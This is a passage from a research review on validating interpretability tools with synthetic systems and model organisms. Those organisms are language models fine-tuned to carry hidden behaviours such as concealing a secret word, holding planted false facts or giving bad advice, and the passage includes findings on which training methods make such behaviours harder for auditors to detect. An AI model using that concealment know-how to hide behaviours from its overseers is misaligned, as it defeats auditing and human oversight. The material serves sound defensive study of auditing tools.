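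Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produced them. In the InterpBench tasks, where the mechanism is known, a tester could instead count how many of the true circuit's connections each candidate keeps. This count would rank a circuit that reproduces the answers through other connections below one that keeps more of the true circuit but makes a few more mistakes.

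## What synthetic results say about ordinary models

Chanin could compare SAEs with a perfect one only by moving the test to synthetic data. The results matter to most researchers only if SCR and TPP have similar faults on real language models. Every test on a compiled program, an invented world or a planted behaviour relies on a similar argument:

1. The editing method matches the oracle on synthetic systems.
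2. Ordinary models resemble those systems in every way that affects whether the method works.
3. The method therefore probably matches the correct intervention in ordinary models too.

A synthetic test gives evidence only for the first premise. The second is hard to check directly, because that would require knowing the correct intervention in an ordinary model, which would make the synthetic test unnecessary. The synthetic model doesn't have to resemble ordinary models in every way. For example, a compiled model's tiny vocabulary may not matter, but its use of a separate axis for each variable may matter a great deal.

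### Why failures count for more

Synthetic systems are usually easier to edit than ordinary models, so a method that works on ordinary models should pass a synthetic test, but one that doesn't may pass too. Suppose half of all editing methods work on ordinary models, and that 95% of those pass an easy synthetic test, along with 60% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a method works on ordinary models from 50% to $0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) = 61\%$, and a failure lowers it to $0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 11\%$.

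This calculation assumes that good methods rarely fail the test. If they failed 40% of the time, as the bad ones do here, a failure would leave the chance at 50%. Good methods could fail that often if the synthetic system lacks something they need, as InterpBench's models lack gradients of ordinary size.

A method can also fail a test because the reference is wrong, as happened with the three circuit-search algorithms tested on a Tracr model. The failure of Matching Pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench is stronger evidence against the method, because the benchmark's true directions are known.

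### The microprocessor study

Neuroscientists have the same problem, since nobody has a complete and correct account of how a brain computes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor family in the Apple I and the Atari video game system, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

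*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tested ablation on a simulated processor by disabling its transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, and have no special connection to any game, but a naive researcher might have concluded that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

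Other methods did little better. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them directly helped set it. A method that infers influence when one signal helps predict another correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

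Jonas and Kording warn against generalising freely from processors to brains, but they also argue that we can't excuse these failures by pointing to the differences between the two. The chip should be easier to understand than a brain because it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and can be used for any experiment. It also seems to have little redundancy, since 44% of its transistors are each essential to all three games. In a system with more backups, disabling one part would reveal even less.

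The ablation test examined whether the processor could start a game, which involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that ablation might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. The test's failure is therefore stronger evidence against using ablation to study broad behaviours than against using it to study a narrow task, such as identifying indirect objects.

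Such tests are useful because the methods produced plausible findings. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that people can easily come up with plausible stories about complex systems, even though these systems are hard to understand.

### Planted behaviours leave readable traces

A model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to have a known, unusual behaviour so that they can test tools on it. It is more realistic than a compiled program because it starts as an ordinary language model. Researchers can also check an edit that removes the behaviour against a model that had the same training without the examples of that behaviour. But they usually plant the behaviour by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples.

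*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that narrow finetuning can make the trained behaviour unrealistically easy to find. The study covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included models that gave bad medical or financial advice, models trained to conceal a secret word, and one that acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

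The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web passages through each model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then applied Patchscope to these averages. Patchscope inserts a vector into a model's run on a simple prompt and records which tokens become likely. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the planted behaviour, depending on the model and the type of organism. Adding the average difference to the activations also changed what the models wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with a planted preference for cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

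An AI agent then tried to work out what each organism had learned. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject and 4 or more required specific details.

| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
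| Ordinary answers and 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always representing cakes, regardless of the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference with the original model's value. All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. The Qwen and Llama models predicted ordinary web text better, as overfitting would imply. Gemma predicted it slightly worse, but control directions had a similar effect, so the test on web text is uninformative for that model. Broad chat training left little or no trace, which also suggests that narrow data is the cause.

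The main remedy tested was mixing in unrelated web text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent no longer averaged a grade above 2. But the organisms also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer documents had a similar drawback, and suppressing the relevant concept during training helped only a little.

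These traces could mislead someone testing an edit, because subtracting the average difference might weaken a planted behaviour but not one learned from varied data. Minder and colleagues did not compare such an edit with an oracle. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, also suspect that narrowly trained behaviours are more fragile than others. If they are right, an edit could remove a planted behaviour but fail to remove the same behaviour learned in the usual way.

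### The Model Organism Lottery

Model organisms with the same behaviour can also differ greatly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and found that behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations. However, they did not explicitly ensure that the behaviours were equally strong, and a model that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to catch.

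Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They released the study in July 2026 and expanded it in October to 61 trained organisms, built from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about one billion parameters. They planted three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military subjects.

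They compared seven training methods. Six added a separate round of training to a finished model, using demonstrations, synthetic documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. They tried each of these three with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, mixed the examples into the DPO stage of the model's general training, where they made up less than 2.5% of the data. This is closer to how a model might pick up an unwanted behaviour by accident.

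The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until organisms with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. On test prompts, nearly all of them showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's.

They tested four tools, each applied to the difference between the organism's activations and those of an earlier version of the model:

- Activation oracles, the models that describe another model's activations in plain language.
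- Activation steering, which adds the average difference to the activations while the model writes.
- The logit lens, which converts an activation directly into token probabilities using the model's final weights.
- The Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how activations change between layers.

For the first two tools, an AI investigator had to identify the planted behaviour without being told what it was, while for the two lenses, a judge that knew the behaviour counted the relevant tokens.

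The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo organisms that mention submarines. The last two columns give the total probability of relevant tokens in the model's last two layers.

| Training method | Responses with the behaviour | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Separate DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Separate DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
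| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

With the logit lens, the behaviour was about 20 times as visible in the last layer after training on unmixed demonstrations as after integrated DPO, although the integrated DPO organism mentioned submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the organism trained on unmixed demonstrations had the lowest score of the five. A researcher who tested only one organism at one layer could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the logit lens, depending on which organism and layer they chose.

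The ranking of training methods also changed with the planted behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Most consistently, integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food, but that score came from a layer where the signal for this behaviour was no stronger than the noise.

Mixing in unrelated data hid the behaviour less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on the OLMo organisms, it made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. When the researchers generated new training examples for the submarine behaviour, the resulting organisms were harder to interpret, even though they showed the behaviour about as often. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the researchers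 checked this only for the false facts about cakes, which were already hard to detect.

They also trained 96 "student" models on text generated by organisms or by models prompted to show the behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. With activation oracles, the investigator was right 41.1% of the time on trained organisms but only 16.3% of the time on their students. For students of organisms trained with DPO, the figure was 5.6%. This may be because students learn the behaviour from a model's ordinary responses and so don't pick up the odd style of the original training data.

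SAEs performed so poorly that the researchers left them out of the main results. On unrelated prompts, the share of active latents related to the planted behaviour exceeded the noise level in only one of 12 Gemma organisms. On military prompts, the share exceeded it in all five submarine organisms, but an investigator would have had to know to try such prompts.

Szablewski and colleagues conclude that organisms built in only one way are weak proxies for judging interpretability tools, and that no single organism's result means much by itself. The evidence supports this. In the July version, they also conclude that current tools are less capable than earlier work suggested. That is harder to establish, because a different mix of training methods would have produced different average scores. All the organisms are also small, and those matched on how often they show a behaviour may still differ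 in other ways.

### Harder to read is not the same as more realistic

The model organism whose behaviour is hardest to find may not be the best one, because nobody knows how visible a naturally learned behaviour should be. A behaviour can also be hard to find because training has damaged the model.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 organisms from the Lottery study. The logit lens revealed planted behaviour more clearly in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and in those with better chat responses (0.61). Results were mixed for 163 organisms they built with demographic biases in medical reasoning. For a racial bias, organisms with better medical accuracy revealed more through the Jacobian lens (0.49), but for a gender bias, organisms with better chat responses revealed less (−0.40). These are only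 correlations, but they suggest that damage to an organism's abilities can hide a behaviour in some cases and expose it in others.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over ordinary fine-tuning, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the original model:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one age-biased organism, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, but values of 0.6 or less weakened it too much. Medical accuracy moved closer to the original model's as $q$ fell.

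Wang and colleagues also advise against routinely mixing in chat data, while Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In Wang and colleagues' medical organisms, there was little for mixing to remove, because the unmixed versions had almost no readable trace. Mixing also changed how the models wrote. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. It is sensible to measure the trace first and mix in other data only if there is one. Even then, as Wang and colleagues concede, an organism can score well on every measure of realism and still be unrealistic.

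### What the designer builds in

Other synthetic tests have limits that better fine-tuning would not remove. SynthSAEBench builds in the assumption about features that SAEs are based on, so a good score cannot show that a language model has features of that kind. Likewise, an editing method built on the same five dependencies that Hase and colleagues used could match their Bayesian reference and still misrepresent how ordinary facts depend on one another.

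Developers can also tune a method to the generator, even without meaning to. Suppose 20 settings of an editing method work equally well on ordinary models, but their scores on one generator have a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 20 will typically score about 0.09 above the average just because it suits that generator. This is a realistic worry because the agreement between SCR scores and the true features varied widely between versions of the same synthetic data.

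A planted mechanism may also lack backups like the heads that take over from an ablated name mover in GPT-2 Small. InterpBench's training discourages such backups because an interchange intervention has to change the output exactly as the program requires, and a backup that restored the old answer would increase the training loss. An edit to one component might therefore work completely in InterpBench but only partly in a model with backups.

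These problems are hard to avoid altogether. To know the right answer, researchers have to force a model to use a particular mechanism, which makes the model less natural. If they let it learn naturally, they don't know exactly what mechanism it learned.

### Making the inference stronger

Synthetic tests can still provide good evidence about ordinary models if researchers design them to test how closely the synthetic systems resemble those models. Researchers can develop a method on some generators and report its results on others that they didn't use to design it. They can also change one property at a time, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did with the overlap between features. If an editing method gets worse as the synthetic system becomes more realistic, its success on the easiest version is a poor guide to its performance on an ordinary model.

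Testing a method on several constructions is more useful than running more prompts on one. If the method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.30 across constructions, its average over seven has a standard error of about $0.30/\sqrt{7} = 0.11$. With a single organism, the uncertainty from its construction stays at 0.30 even after thousands of extra prompts. The seven constructions may still all differ from natural training in the same way, so the 0.11 measures only the uncertainty in generalising to other organisms of the same kinds.

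Szablewski and colleagues measured noise by applying the judge for one behaviour to organisms with a different behaviour, so any apparent success had to be false. A test of edits could use a similar control, applying an edit for one planted behaviour to an organism that has a different one. If the edit still appears to work, the measure is probably detecting general damage.

The most direct check is to rank several editing methods on synthetic systems, then rank them again on an ordinary model for which an oracle edit exists. For example, researchers could measure how well each method matches activation patches on the indirect object task. If the rankings agree, the synthetic systems probably resemble ordinary models in the ways that matter for that kind of edit. Geng and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for circuits found by discovery algorithms. The three kinds of replacement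 signal had the same order of reliability in InterpBench and in ordinarily trained models, but error rates were higher in the ordinary models. Results on the synthetic models therefore predicted which procedure was better, but not how often it would be wrong.

Understanding a mechanism can also justify extending a result to ordinary models. Cloud and Slocum argue that results from narrow fine-tuning can generalise when researchers understand a phenomenon well enough to say why it should occur elsewhere. They add that some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so organisms made this way are directly relevant to those products. The clearest example for editing is that an edit at the last token of a subject's name inserts the same value whether "is" or "is not" follows. This happens because GPT-style models process each token without seeing later ones, so it holds for both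 toy and large models.
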